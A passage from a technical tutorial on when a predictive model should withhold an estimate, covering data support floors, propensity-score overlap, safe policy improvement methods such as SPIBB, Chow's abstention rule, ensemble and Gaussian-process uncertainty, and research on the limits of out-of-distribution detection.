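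The term a matters because the models' predictions can agree and still be wrong. In a test of whether a protein pumps compounds out of cells, the ensemble's predictions for the drug pemirolast were wrong even though they varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.028. A guard based on agreement alone would have treated the drug as one of the safest cases. The drug fell within the reliability-density neighbourhood only after the developers widened the radii enough to cover about 70% of the test compounds.

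On two larger datasets, covering genetic mutations and liver enzyme inhibition, accuracy fell steadily as the radii grew, and the pattern was similar on two separate test sets. The decline was less steady with density alone. On the protein dataset, however, the ensemble's spread alone scored better on the developers' own measure of a good guard. The developers also tried requiring a new compound to fall within the radii of several training compounds, from 2 up to 30, but found no benefit. A higher floor is therefore not necessarily better, at least when the radii already reflect local accuracy.

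Since one training compound is enough to admit a new one, the method might not stop query B. Suppose every example in the toy set starts with a radius of 0.3. If the ensemble predicts the example at 1.4 consistently and correctly, its radius stays near 0.29 and B passes. If s is 0.70 and a is 0.35, the radius falls to about 0.03 and B fails. A flexible model can reproduce an answer it has trained on even when that answer is a typing error, so the builder should calculate both terms for each example using only models that did not train on it.

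## Checking support before trusting an estimate of what an action would do

Only cases in which someone took an action support an estimate of its effect, so that estimate can lack support even when the situation is familiar.

Suppose the ten examples in the toy set are patients, and doctors gave a drug only to the three at −1.5, −1.2 and 1.4. Query A, at −0.6, has six neighbours within 0.5, but none of them received the drug. A model will still estimate how A would respond to the drug, by extending the pattern it fitted to the three treated patients. Neither an OOD bound on the patient's measurements nor a count of similar patients can detect this missing support.

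### Overlap

Statisticians call the missing condition overlap: in each kind of case, each action has a real chance of being the one taken. With two actions, the chance of the first is the propensity score:

e(x) = P(action taken | x)

Overlap requires the probability of treatment, e(x), to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every x, because estimating an effect requires both treated and untreated cases. In practice, e(x) should not be close to 0 or 1 either. If doctors treated 5 of 1,000 similar patients, the estimated effect is about as precise as one from 20 patients split evenly between treated and untreated, because nearly all the noise comes from the five treated patients.

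More records of the same kind help only if doctors sometimes take the action. If a hospital rule forbids the drug for patients like A, ten more years of that hospital's records will include no such patients who were treated, and the builder needs a trial or data from elsewhere. Overlap isn't sufficient either. If doctors gave the drug to sicker patients based on signs that the records don't contain, the comparison is misleading however many treated and untreated cases there are.

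### Trimming by propensity score

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, looked for the part of a dataset where the average effect can be estimated most precisely. Their rule of thumb is to discard every case whose estimated propensity score is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

If outcomes are equally noisy with and without the action, the noise a case contributes is proportional to 1/(e(1 − e)), where e is its propensity. This ratio is 4 at a propensity of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01. Suppose 900 cases have a propensity of 0.5 and 100 have a propensity of 0.01. Discarding the 100 reduces the variance of the estimated average effect by about two-thirds, even though it leaves fewer cases.

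Discarding cases changes what is being estimated, because the estimate then covers only the cases that remain. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) acknowledged this in the title of an earlier version, *Moving the Goalposts*. This is the desired result for a guard, because the system should withhold its estimate for the discarded cases.

A limit on the propensity score does not replace a count, though. A group of 20 patients with a propensity of 0.1 meets the limit with only about two treated patients, while a group of a million with a propensity of 0.005 fails it with about 5,000. *Inference on Finite Population Treatment Effects Under Limited Overlap* (Hong, Leung and Li, 2018) studies the second situation, in which the propensity approaches zero as the dataset grows. The score is also an estimate, usually from another fitted model that may be extrapolating.

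### The extrapolation check of King and Zeng

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) proposed a check that needs no propensity model. The builder takes a case, replaces its action with the one in question, and checks whether the altered case lies inside the convex hull of the data. The builder also calculates what share of the data lies near the altered case, where distance is the average difference across the variables, with each difference divided by that variable's range.

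In the toy example, query A with the drug passes the hull test. A patient either receives the drug or doesn't, so the point can only be a weighted average of treated patients, and −0.6 lies between −1.2 and 1.4. The hull again includes a region with no relevant data, so the second test matters more.

That test has a weakness when there are many variables. If the action is one of 20 variables, a logged case with the opposite action is only 0.05 further away than one with the same action, so it can easily count as near. Counting only cases with the action in question is safer.

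### Effective sample size

Often the question is how a whole new policy would perform, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The builder can estimate this from cases logged under the existing policy by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often:

w = probability of the logged action under the new policy / its probability under the existing policy

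The estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes. If a few cases have most of the weight, it is much noisier than the number of cases suggests. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For independent outcomes with equal variance, this is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. (It differs from the correction for repeated measurements, which deals with correlated cases.)

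Suppose the existing policy gives a drug to 2% of patients and the new one would give it to 51%. In 100 logged cases, the two treated patients each have a weight of 0.51/0.02 = 25.5, and the other 98 have a weight of 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

| | Cases | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 98 | 0.5 | 49 | 24.5 |
| Treated | 2 | 25.5 | 51 | 1,300.5 |
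| Total | 100 | | 100 | 1,325 |

The effective sample size is 100²/1,325, or about 7.5 cases. If one of the two treated patients had died instead of recovering, the estimated recovery rate would be 25.5 percentage points lower.

A high effective sample size can be misleading if the important cases are missing. There is a 13% chance that 100 logged cases include no treated patient. Every weight is then 0.5 and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, although the data contain nothing about what the new policy would do for half the patients. A builder should also check the average weight, which reveals the problem because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5.

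The weights multiply when a policy makes several decisions in a row. With these two policies, each additional decision requires about 13 times as many cases for the same precision. Researchers who work on long sequences of decisions have therefore often counted the data behind each decision instead.

### From exploration to caution

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which action to take in each state from the rewards that follow. The return is the sum of those rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Support is most naturally measured for each state-action pair, by counting how many times that action appears in the data for that state.

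A count threshold appeared early in the field, but its purpose was to encourage exploration. The R-MAX algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gives a state-action pair the highest possible value until the system has tried it a set number of times, which leads the system to try unknown pairs. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) generalised the idea. Its learner must either give a prediction within a set tolerance or output "I don't know", which it can do only a limited number of times. Each time it does, it can observe the right answer and learn from it.

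Offline reinforcement learning removes that opportunity, because the system has only a fixed log of past decisions. Optimism about unknown pairs is then dangerous. Suppose 20 actions each succeed 10% of the time and the log contains one trial of each. There is an 88% chance that at least one action succeeded in its only trial, and a system that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose such an action. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it.

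In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) describe a reversal of R-MAX that they call R-MIN. It gives every state-action pair at or below the support threshold the worst possible value, so the new policy avoids those pairs and the routes likely to lead to them.

### Copying the existing policy where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced a less drastic rule, known as SPIBB. It uses the policy that produced the log as the fallback:

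1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the log.
2. If a pair appears fewer than N times, give the action the same probability in that state as the existing policy does.
3. In each state, give the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the floor.
4. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat until nothing changes.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a state that has four actions, two of them below the floor. They also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it.

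| Action | Estimated value | Meets the floor | Existing policy | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate comes from too few cases, so neither version chooses that action more often than before. The second version drops action 1 because its estimate is low. The second version often worked better in the experiments, but the proof of safety covers only the first.

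SPIBB requires the existing policy's probability of choosing each action. If people made the decisions, the builder usually has to estimate these probabilities from the same log, a case that *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses. The recorded state must also contain what matters for the decision, or one count will mix different situations. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) extends the method to partly hidden states by counting combinations of the latest observation and a memory of earlier ones. This makes the situations within each count more alike but leaves fewer cases in each.

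### What a guarantee costs

Laroche and colleagues start from a result by Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016). It gives the number of observations that every pair needs before a builder can safely choose the policy that looks best in the data:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2SA·2^S / δ)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible size of the return. If every state-action pair has at least N observations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the existing policy's.

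With 25 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95, returns of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the first factor is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6. N is therefore about 8.2 million observations for each of the 100 state-action pairs.

Estimating a plain rate took only 185 cases for the same tolerance and confidence. The difference comes mostly from the discount factor, because small errors in the estimated chances of moving between states add up over many steps. In this example, the errors for each pair can therefore total at most 0.0025. The term 2^S allows for an action that could lead to any combination of states. If the builder knows that each action can lead to only four states, 2^4 replaces 2^25, but the floor is still 3.5 million.

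SPIBB's advantage is that pairs may fall below the floor, but its own guarantee has a looser constant. Laroche and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SA·2^S / δ)) − predicted gain

where the predicted gain is the new policy's advantage over the existing one in the model estimated from the log. If the builder counts on no predicted gain, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 33 million observations for each pair that the policy may change. They suspect that a tighter constant holds but have not proved it.

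Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduced the requirement by treating each move as a chain of two-way choices: the system goes to the first state or it doesn't, and if not, it goes to the second or it doesn't, and so on. Each choice has only two outcomes, so the term 2^S disappears and the floor grows with the logarithm of the number of states. A second version replaces the general inequality with a more exact interval for a two-way probability. Their formulas give these floors for the same example and for one with 100 states:

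| Guarantee | 25 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs must meet the floor | 8.2 million | 25 million |
| SPIBB, original bound | 33 million | 101 million |
| SPIBB, two-way choices | 18 million | 22 million |
| SPIBB, two-way choices and exact interval | 13 million | 17 million |

The improvement is large for big problems, but Wienhöft and colleagues themselves call the resulting floors infeasible in practice.

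Builders therefore choose N by experiment. With a floor of 20 in the 25-state example, the original bound allows a loss of about 128 before subtracting any predicted gain. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2. The bound therefore guarantees nothing useful, and only testing can give confidence in such a floor.

### Floors that worked in experiments

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid. The system starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The existing policy had an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had 0.6. They ran the test 100,000 times, each time generating a fresh log, training a policy on it and measuring that policy's true performance. They reported the average over all runs and the mean of the worst 1%.

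Ordinary offline learning, with no floor, beat the existing policy on average. In its worst 1% of runs, it did much worse than the existing policy, sometimes even with large logs, because that policy took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them. SPIBB with a floor of 20 stayed safe in the worst 1% and came close to the best possible policy when the log was large. The provably safe version was slightly unsafe only with low floors and logs of ten trajectories, each a complete run from start to finish.

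They then collected the logs with a policy that chose actions at random, but kept the same existing policy as the fallback. Ordinary learning became safe with 100 trajectories, as expected when every action has a real chance of being chosen in every state. SPIBB was not completely safe when the floor was 10 or less and the log had 20 trajectories or fewer.

The second test used randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions. Laroche and colleagues varied the quality of the existing policy from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between random behaviour and the best possible policy. When that policy was poor, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small logs and was safe, since almost any change was an improvement. When it was very good, only the SPIBB methods, with a floor of 10, avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs, and lower floors made the variant slightly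 unsafe. The floor therefore needs to be higher when the policy being replaced is good.

Later experiments used a wide range of floors. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, used 200 and 1,000. They pooled the counts of pairs known to share the same probabilities, such as the chance of slipping on any square of an icy grid. In some tests, this reduced the data required by a factor of more than 100. But some runs performed worse than the existing policy, and pooling made these losses larger because one wrong estimate affected many pairs. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, raising the floor from 200 to 1,000 reduced the losses while keeping the savings in data.

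Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used floors of only 3 to 7. On a grid with holes in the ice, SPIBB trained on small logs produced policies that took unsafe actions and never reached the goal. This was partly because SPIBB falls back on the existing policy wherever data are scarce, copying its mistakes, and the existing policy here was half random. The paper adds a shield, which calculates the highest plausible chance that an action leads to an unsafe state and blocks the action if that chance is too high, even when the action comes from the fallback. In a maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. The shield requires the builder to know which states are unsafe and which moves are possible.

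So a floor of 5 to 20 is a reasonable starting point for a small problem, but it isn't a general standard. These environments were simulations with known dynamics, so the researchers could measure every policy's performance exactly, which a builder with only a log can't do.

### Pseudo-counts for continuous states

If the state consists of continuous measurements, the same state almost never occurs twice and every exact count is 0 or 1. A pseudo-count also gives partial credit for similar states. Laroche and colleagues used a simple version for a simulated helicopter, whose state consists of its position and velocity in two dimensions:

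pseudo-count(x, a) = Σ max(0, 1 − d(x, xᵢ))

The sum covers only logged cases with the same action a, and d is ordinary distance. If four such cases lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, they contribute 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the pseudo-count is 1.4. Other versions derive the count from a learned model, which works better for images.

The helicopter could apply thrust in nine ways and earned more the closer it landed to a target. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, with 300 runs for each setting. Without a floor, the trained policies did worse than the existing one on average, and the worst tenth of runs received the lowest possible score. With a floor of 1, the trained policies beat the existing one on average, but they needed a floor of at least 8 to beat it in the worst tenth of runs. In a preliminary test on a single log, networks trained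 without a floor produced very different policies depending on the random seed. With a floor of 4 or more, the results were stable.

A pseudo-count floor of 8 is not comparable with a floor of 8 on the grid, because pseudo-counts depend on the choice of units, as nearest-neighbour distances do. Eight exact matches are also better evidence than a larger number of loosely similar cases. The proof of safety does not extend to neural networks.

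### Soft floors

SPIBB's floor creates the same kind of jump as a hard floor on group size, since one more case can turn a pair that the policy must copy into one it can change freely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the jump with a budget for each state:

Σ e(x, a) · |new probability − existing probability| ≤ ε

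The sum covers all the actions, and e(x, a) is an error bound proportional to 1/√n for a pair seen n times. Suppose three actions have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, and the budget is 0.3. The new policy can move all its probability from the second action to the first, which uses 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the whole budget. It can move only a quarter of its probability from the second action to the third, because moving all of it would use 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2.

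In the random environments with a very good existing policy, the soft version of SPIBB beat the original both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It also did better on the helicopter task and was less sensitive to how its parameter was set. In the worst 0.1% of runs, it was slightly unsafe only with the best existing policies and fewer than 20 trajectories.

Nadjahi and colleagues also presented the method as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relies on an assumption that can fail. The assumption is that the expected error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to either of two end states with equal probability. Each end state appears in the log about half as often as the first state, so its error is about √2, or 1.41, times as large. This exceeds the limit, which is 1.05 when γ = 0.95.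 Scholl and colleagues developed a version that is provably safe, but found that its bound is useful only with huge amounts of data. A heuristic version did best in their tests.

### Penalties in current offline reinforcement learning

Most current methods for large problems discourage unsupported actions without setting a count that an action must reach. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common approaches. One penalises the new policy for departing from the logged actions, so that training maximises something like

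estimated value − β · distance from the logged behaviour

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The other lowers the estimated values of unsupported actions, so that the policy has less reason to choose them. Both work with continuous states and neural networks, and neither requires a pseudo-count. But a policy trained in either way still returns an action in every state and doesn't indicate when the support is poor. Wienhöft and colleagues also point out that general offline methods often ignore whether the new policy reliably improves on the existing one.

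The strength of a penalty can be as hard to choose as a minimum count. One older method subtracts κ/√n from the reward of a state-action pair seen n times. On the five-by-five grid, Laroche and colleagues found that this method did very well on average with κ = 0.003, though some runs on small logs were catastrophic. At 0.002 it behaved almost as if there were no penalty, and at 0.004 the system avoided the poorly explored area around the goal and never collected the reward.

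A penalty can also fail to exclude actions with no data. Scholl and colleagues tested a method that lowers each action's value according to its estimated variance, and it sometimes chose actions that never appeared in the log. Performance improved substantially when they set the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible, which is equivalent to a minimum-support threshold of one.

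## How the guards relate to abstention based on the model's own uncertainty

An OOD bound and a support floor compare an input with the training data. A system can also withhold an estimate when the model's output suggests that the estimate is probably wrong. This kind of abstention usually takes the least extra computation, since the model has already computed most of what the system needs. It often flags different inputs from the two guards, and sometimes flags inputs that they accept.

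### Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the system should

abstain if 1 − p > c

If a wrong reading of a scan costs £200 and a specialist's review costs £10, then c, the cost of abstaining relative to the cost of an error, is 0.05. The system should answer only when p, its estimated probability of being right, is at least 95%. With two classes, the more likely class always has a probability of at least one half, so a system with c of 0.5 or more never abstains.

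Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that some errors are often worse than others. When they are, a single confidence threshold is wrong. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 2. At a 3% chance of disease, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 3, so the system should ask for a review even though it is 97% sure. At a 65% chance, answering "ill" has an expected loss of 1.75, less than that of a review, so the system should answer. It should abstain when the chance of disease is between 2% and 60%.

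No other rule has a lower expected loss, provided p is the true probability. A model only estimates p, and its estimates can fail in two ways. They can be badly calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 95% are right only 85% of the time. Builders can often correct this on a calibration set. The estimates can also rank inputs wrongly. If a model gives a wrong answer 99% and a right one 95%, rescaling these to 90% and 80% still ranks the wrong answer higher. Rabanser stresses that no correction that preserves the order of the scores can fix this, so at a given coverage the system withholds the same answers as before.

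### Scores from a single model

The raw scores z that a classifier's softmax converts into probabilities are called logits. Builders derive several uncertainty scores from the logits and the probabilities:

- One minus the top-class probability, which is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline and the quantity in Chow's rule.
- Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread.
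- Energy, −ln Σ exp(z), which uses the logits directly.

Entropy and top-class probability rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are three. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top value, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits.

Energy contains information that the softmax removes. The softmax depends only on the difference between logits, so (2, 0) and (10, 8) both give a top-class probability of 88%, but their energies are −2.1 and −10.1. Large logits tend to go with familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. But energy isn't a probability, so a builder can't use it in Chow's rule and has to set its threshold on a calibration set.

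### Disagreement within an ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities and can apply Chow's rule to the result. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that requires less computation. It runs one network many times, switching off a random part of it each time.

An ensemble also allows a split of the total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts:

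H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + epistemic part

H is the entropy. The average on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that each network has by itself. The remainder measures how much the networks disagree, and statisticians call it the mutual information. Two networks and two classes are enough to show how it works:

| Probabilities from the two networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
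|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 and 50–50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99–1 and 1–99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99–1 and 99–1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The average prediction in the first two rows is 50–50, so Chow's rule treats them alike. Splitting the uncertainty into two parts helps the builder decide what to do next, because more training data should settle the disagreement in the second row but not the coin toss in the first. In the third row, both parts of the uncertainty are small whether or not the answer is right.

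### A model in which uncertainty, distance and support agree

A Gaussian process is a regression model that assumes similar inputs have similar answers and calculates how uncertain it remains about the average answer at any input. Suppose this uncertainty has a variance of 1 before the model sees any data, and each observed answer contains noise with a variance of 0.25. After training, the variance at x is

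v(x) = 1 − kᵀ(K + 0.25·I)⁻¹k

Here k is the vector of correlations between the average answer at x and the average answers at the training inputs, K is the matrix of correlations among the average answers at the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix.

If all n observations lie exactly at the query, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + 4n). The variance is 0.20 with one observation, 0.08 with three and 0.03 with eight. In this case, a variance limit of 0.1 is equivalent to a minimum support of three observations.

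The variance also grows with distance from the observations. If the correlation between two inputs falls with the distance d between them as exp(−2d²), a single observation leaves a variance of 0.20 at distance 0, 0.71 at distance 0.5 and 0.99 at distance 1. More observations at the same distant point help only a little, because even an unlimited number at distance 0.5 would leave a variance of 0.63.

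With these settings, the variances in the toy set are 0.06 for A, 0.23 for B, 0.75 for the query at 0.7 and 1.00 for C. A limit of 0.1 accepts A and rejects the other three, so a single threshold serves as both guards.

The formula doesn't use the training answers, so if half the examples near A are yes and half are no, A's variance is still 0.06. That disagreement counts as noise, whose variance of 0.25 equals that of a fair coin coded as 0 and 1. A Gaussian process therefore keeps epistemic uncertainty, which behaves like distance and support, separate from aleatoric uncertainty. But the variance can't exceed 1, so it can't distinguish C from an input a hundred times further away, and how quickly it rises depends on the correlation the builder chose.

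Some neural networks build support into their output more directly. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe one, the posterior network, in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. The network estimates a density for each class in its feature space and multiplies it by the number of training examples in that class to get a pseudo-count. It then adds 1 to each pseudo-count and divides the results by their sum to get the class probabilities. Its epistemic score, vacuity, is the number of classes divided by the same sum.

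| Pseudo-counts (yes, no) | Probability of yes | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 30, 0 | 97% | 0.06 |
| 15, 15 | 50% | 0.06 |

A plain decision tree gives a probability of 100% whether its leaf holds one yes example or 30, so the probability doesn't reflect how many examples support it. Adding 1 to both the yes and no counts gives the two leaves different probabilities. The top and bottom rows of the table have the same probability for opposite reasons, and only the vacuity, which measures lack of evidence, distinguishes them.

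### Opposite verdicts on the same query

Most classifiers are not Gaussian processes. Suppose the answers in the toy set change from mostly no to mostly yes around −0.6, and a builder fits a logistic regression:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x + 0.6)))

The model gives yes a probability of 50% at A, 98% at B and 99.9% at C. Its confidence rises with distance from the boundary between yes and no, and nothing in the formula stops the rise where the data end. With c = 0.05, Chow's rule reverses the support floor's verdict on every query:

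| Query | OOD bound of 0.5 | Support floor of 3 | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (−0.6) | use | use | withhold |
| B (1.3) | use | withhold | use |
| C (3.0) | withhold | withhold | use |

A is familiar but ambiguous, so withholding it is right if a review takes little effort. C is unfamiliar, and the 99.9% assumes that the pattern continues for another 1.6 units. If it does, the guards have rejected a correct answer, but if the pattern breaks or C is a faulty reading, Chow's rule has accepted a wrong answer as nearly certain.

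The problem is worse for a semantic shift, because a classifier's probabilities are conditional on one of its known classes being right. A probability of 99% for "truck" rather than "car" does not measure the chance that the picture shows a dog.

### Errors that a better score cannot remove

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a broad criticism of OOD detection on this gap. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that a classifier trained only on its own classes can't be expected to identify inputs from elsewhere. Distance in its feature space shows whether an input's features are unusual, and its output shows whether it can choose among the labels it was trained on. Neither shows whether the input came from a different process.

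They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on three classes of CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. Separating these classes doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and when they showed the network dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. This is another example of feature collapse.

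To find out how much of the error in larger models has this cause, Li and colleagues gave a detector information that a real one would lack. They used four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and three sets of foreign images: unfamiliar ImageNet categories, textures, and plants and animals. For each combination they divided the Mahalanobis distance's shortfall from a perfect AUROC into parts:

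1. Train a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of the foreign images. Its shortfall on held-out images is the error from indistinguishable features.
2. Find the main directions of variation in the two sets of features together, and keep the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that give the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The improvement over using all directions is the error from irrelevant features.
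3. Count whatever remains as other error.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 75%, which rises to 86% with the best directions, and the oracle reaches 92%. Of the 25 points of error, 8 come from indistinguishable features (100 − 92), 11 from irrelevant ones (86 − 75) and 6 from other causes (92 − 86).

Removing irrelevant directions improved the AUROC for unfamiliar ImageNet categories by more than 10 points on average, and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers. But a builder needs examples of the out-of-distribution images to choose the directions, and the best directions vary with the set of images. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for unfamiliar ImageNet categories made textures, plants and animals harder to detect.

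Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong. Their oracle uses a flat boundary, and a detector with a curved one might do better on the same features. Changing the network also changes the features, and the X-ray experiments showed that measuring distance in an unmodified pretrained network can remove most of the error for images from another domain. Increasing model size alone brings slow improvement. Even the largest model Li and colleagues tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features on the unfamiliar ImageNet categories.

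### Ambiguous familiar images and confident mistakes

Scores from the output have the same problem with overlapping features, because the network computes its output from those features. Output scores also have two errors of their own, which correspond to A and C in the toy set.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about these photographs than about others. Output-based scores distinguished these photographs from images of unfamiliar categories with an AUROC of only around 60%. A guard using such a score would raise many of its false alarms on ordinary photographs that contain several classes.

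In an example of the opposite error, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks was given dogs and classified many of them as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence on dogs was indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. Larger networks made a similar mistake with images of stripes, and no output-based score separated these images from ImageNet photographs better than chance.

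These mistakes are common. Across 14 networks and the three foreign sets, the top-class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so about two-thirds of the foreign images passed. Entropy, energy and the largest logit also averaged over 60%. Individual results ranged from 31%, using entropy with one of the vision transformers on textures, to about 85% for a ResNet-18 on unfamiliar ImageNet categories.

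A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse still. It judged 96% of familiar test pairs correctly, but its FPR95 was at least 95% on pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than chance. Its FPR95 was between 83% and 88% on pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

The caption pairs have the same three possible answers as the training pairs, so the shift is closer to a covariate shift. The model may have judged many of these pairs correctly. A guard that accepts them has missed a change of source but might not have let through many errors.

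### Density is not the probability of being foreign

Li and colleagues extend the argument to generative models, which estimate the density p(x) of familiar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign depend on the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)

and knowing the denominator alone doesn't determine it.

They illustrate this with one predictor, for which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, ranks inputs by how high they are, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%. The wrong model detects foreign inputs better because they tend to be higher than the familiar ones in this example. If their mean had been −2, it would have ranked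 them as more familiar than the actual familiar data.

The example shows that a better description of the training data doesn't guarantee a better OOD score. It doesn't help a builder choose between scores, because that requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie. The lack of this information is also what makes OOD detection unlearnable in general.

### Does epistemic uncertainty fade as data grow?

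Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't measure whether an input is foreign, though it seems a natural OOD score because it comes from a lack of data. It shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited training data, a model of fixed form becomes certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input, including foreign ones.

In the straight-line fit, for example, epistemic variance is proportional to leverage, which is 2.19 for C with ten examples. If the training set grew to 1,000 examples with the same mean and spread, C's leverage would fall to 0.02, and with 100,000 it would fall to 0.0002, even though C would be no closer to the data. More examples determine the slope and intercept more precisely, and because the fit uses the same line everywhere, its epistemic variance falls at every x.

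Li and colleagues observed the same effect in a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept a pretrained network's features fixed and used an approximate Bayesian method to estimate a distribution over the last layer's weights instead of a single value for each. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with no epistemic score.

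The fading of epistemic uncertainty as data grow is a serious problem for models whose form is nearly fixed, but a large training set doesn't make every epistemic score useless. In the Gaussian process above, repeating every training example a thousand times would leave the variance at C at about 1.00, because data near one input carry almost no information about a distant one. Deep ensembles fall between these two cases. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, an ensemble trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs detected out-of-distribution images better than a single network did.

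### Their advice and what followed

Li and colleagues advise builders to decide whether a model should cope with a shift or detect it, because improving one can harm the other. They tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class on outlier images. It improved detection of most semantic shifts but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%.

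They consider an explicit class for "anything else" the most natural remedy, but only if its training examples represent what the system will receive. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Pretraining on many classes generally helps. They recommend caution with epistemic scores when familiar data are plentiful, and call for methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

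*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports the same gap on its own tests between detectors with and without access to foreign examples. It also found that one benchmark's supposedly foreign set included a class the model had trained on. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. A poor detection result can therefore come from a contaminated test as well as from a bad score, and a builder should rule out contamination first.

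### Whether confidence or distance predicts errors better

A guard may be good at preventing errors even if it is bad at recognising foreign inputs. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, compared distance-based scores with confidence scores on ten chemical data sets, using six types of classifier. They used each score to rank the compounds from the surest positive to the surest negative, then calculated the AUROC. On average, no distance-based score ranked above a confidence score for any classifier.

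These are their results for random forests. The middle column comes from a test of whether compounds cause mutations:

| Score | AUROC, mutation data | Average rank among 11 scores | Data sets where it beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 87% | 1.95 | 10 of 10 |
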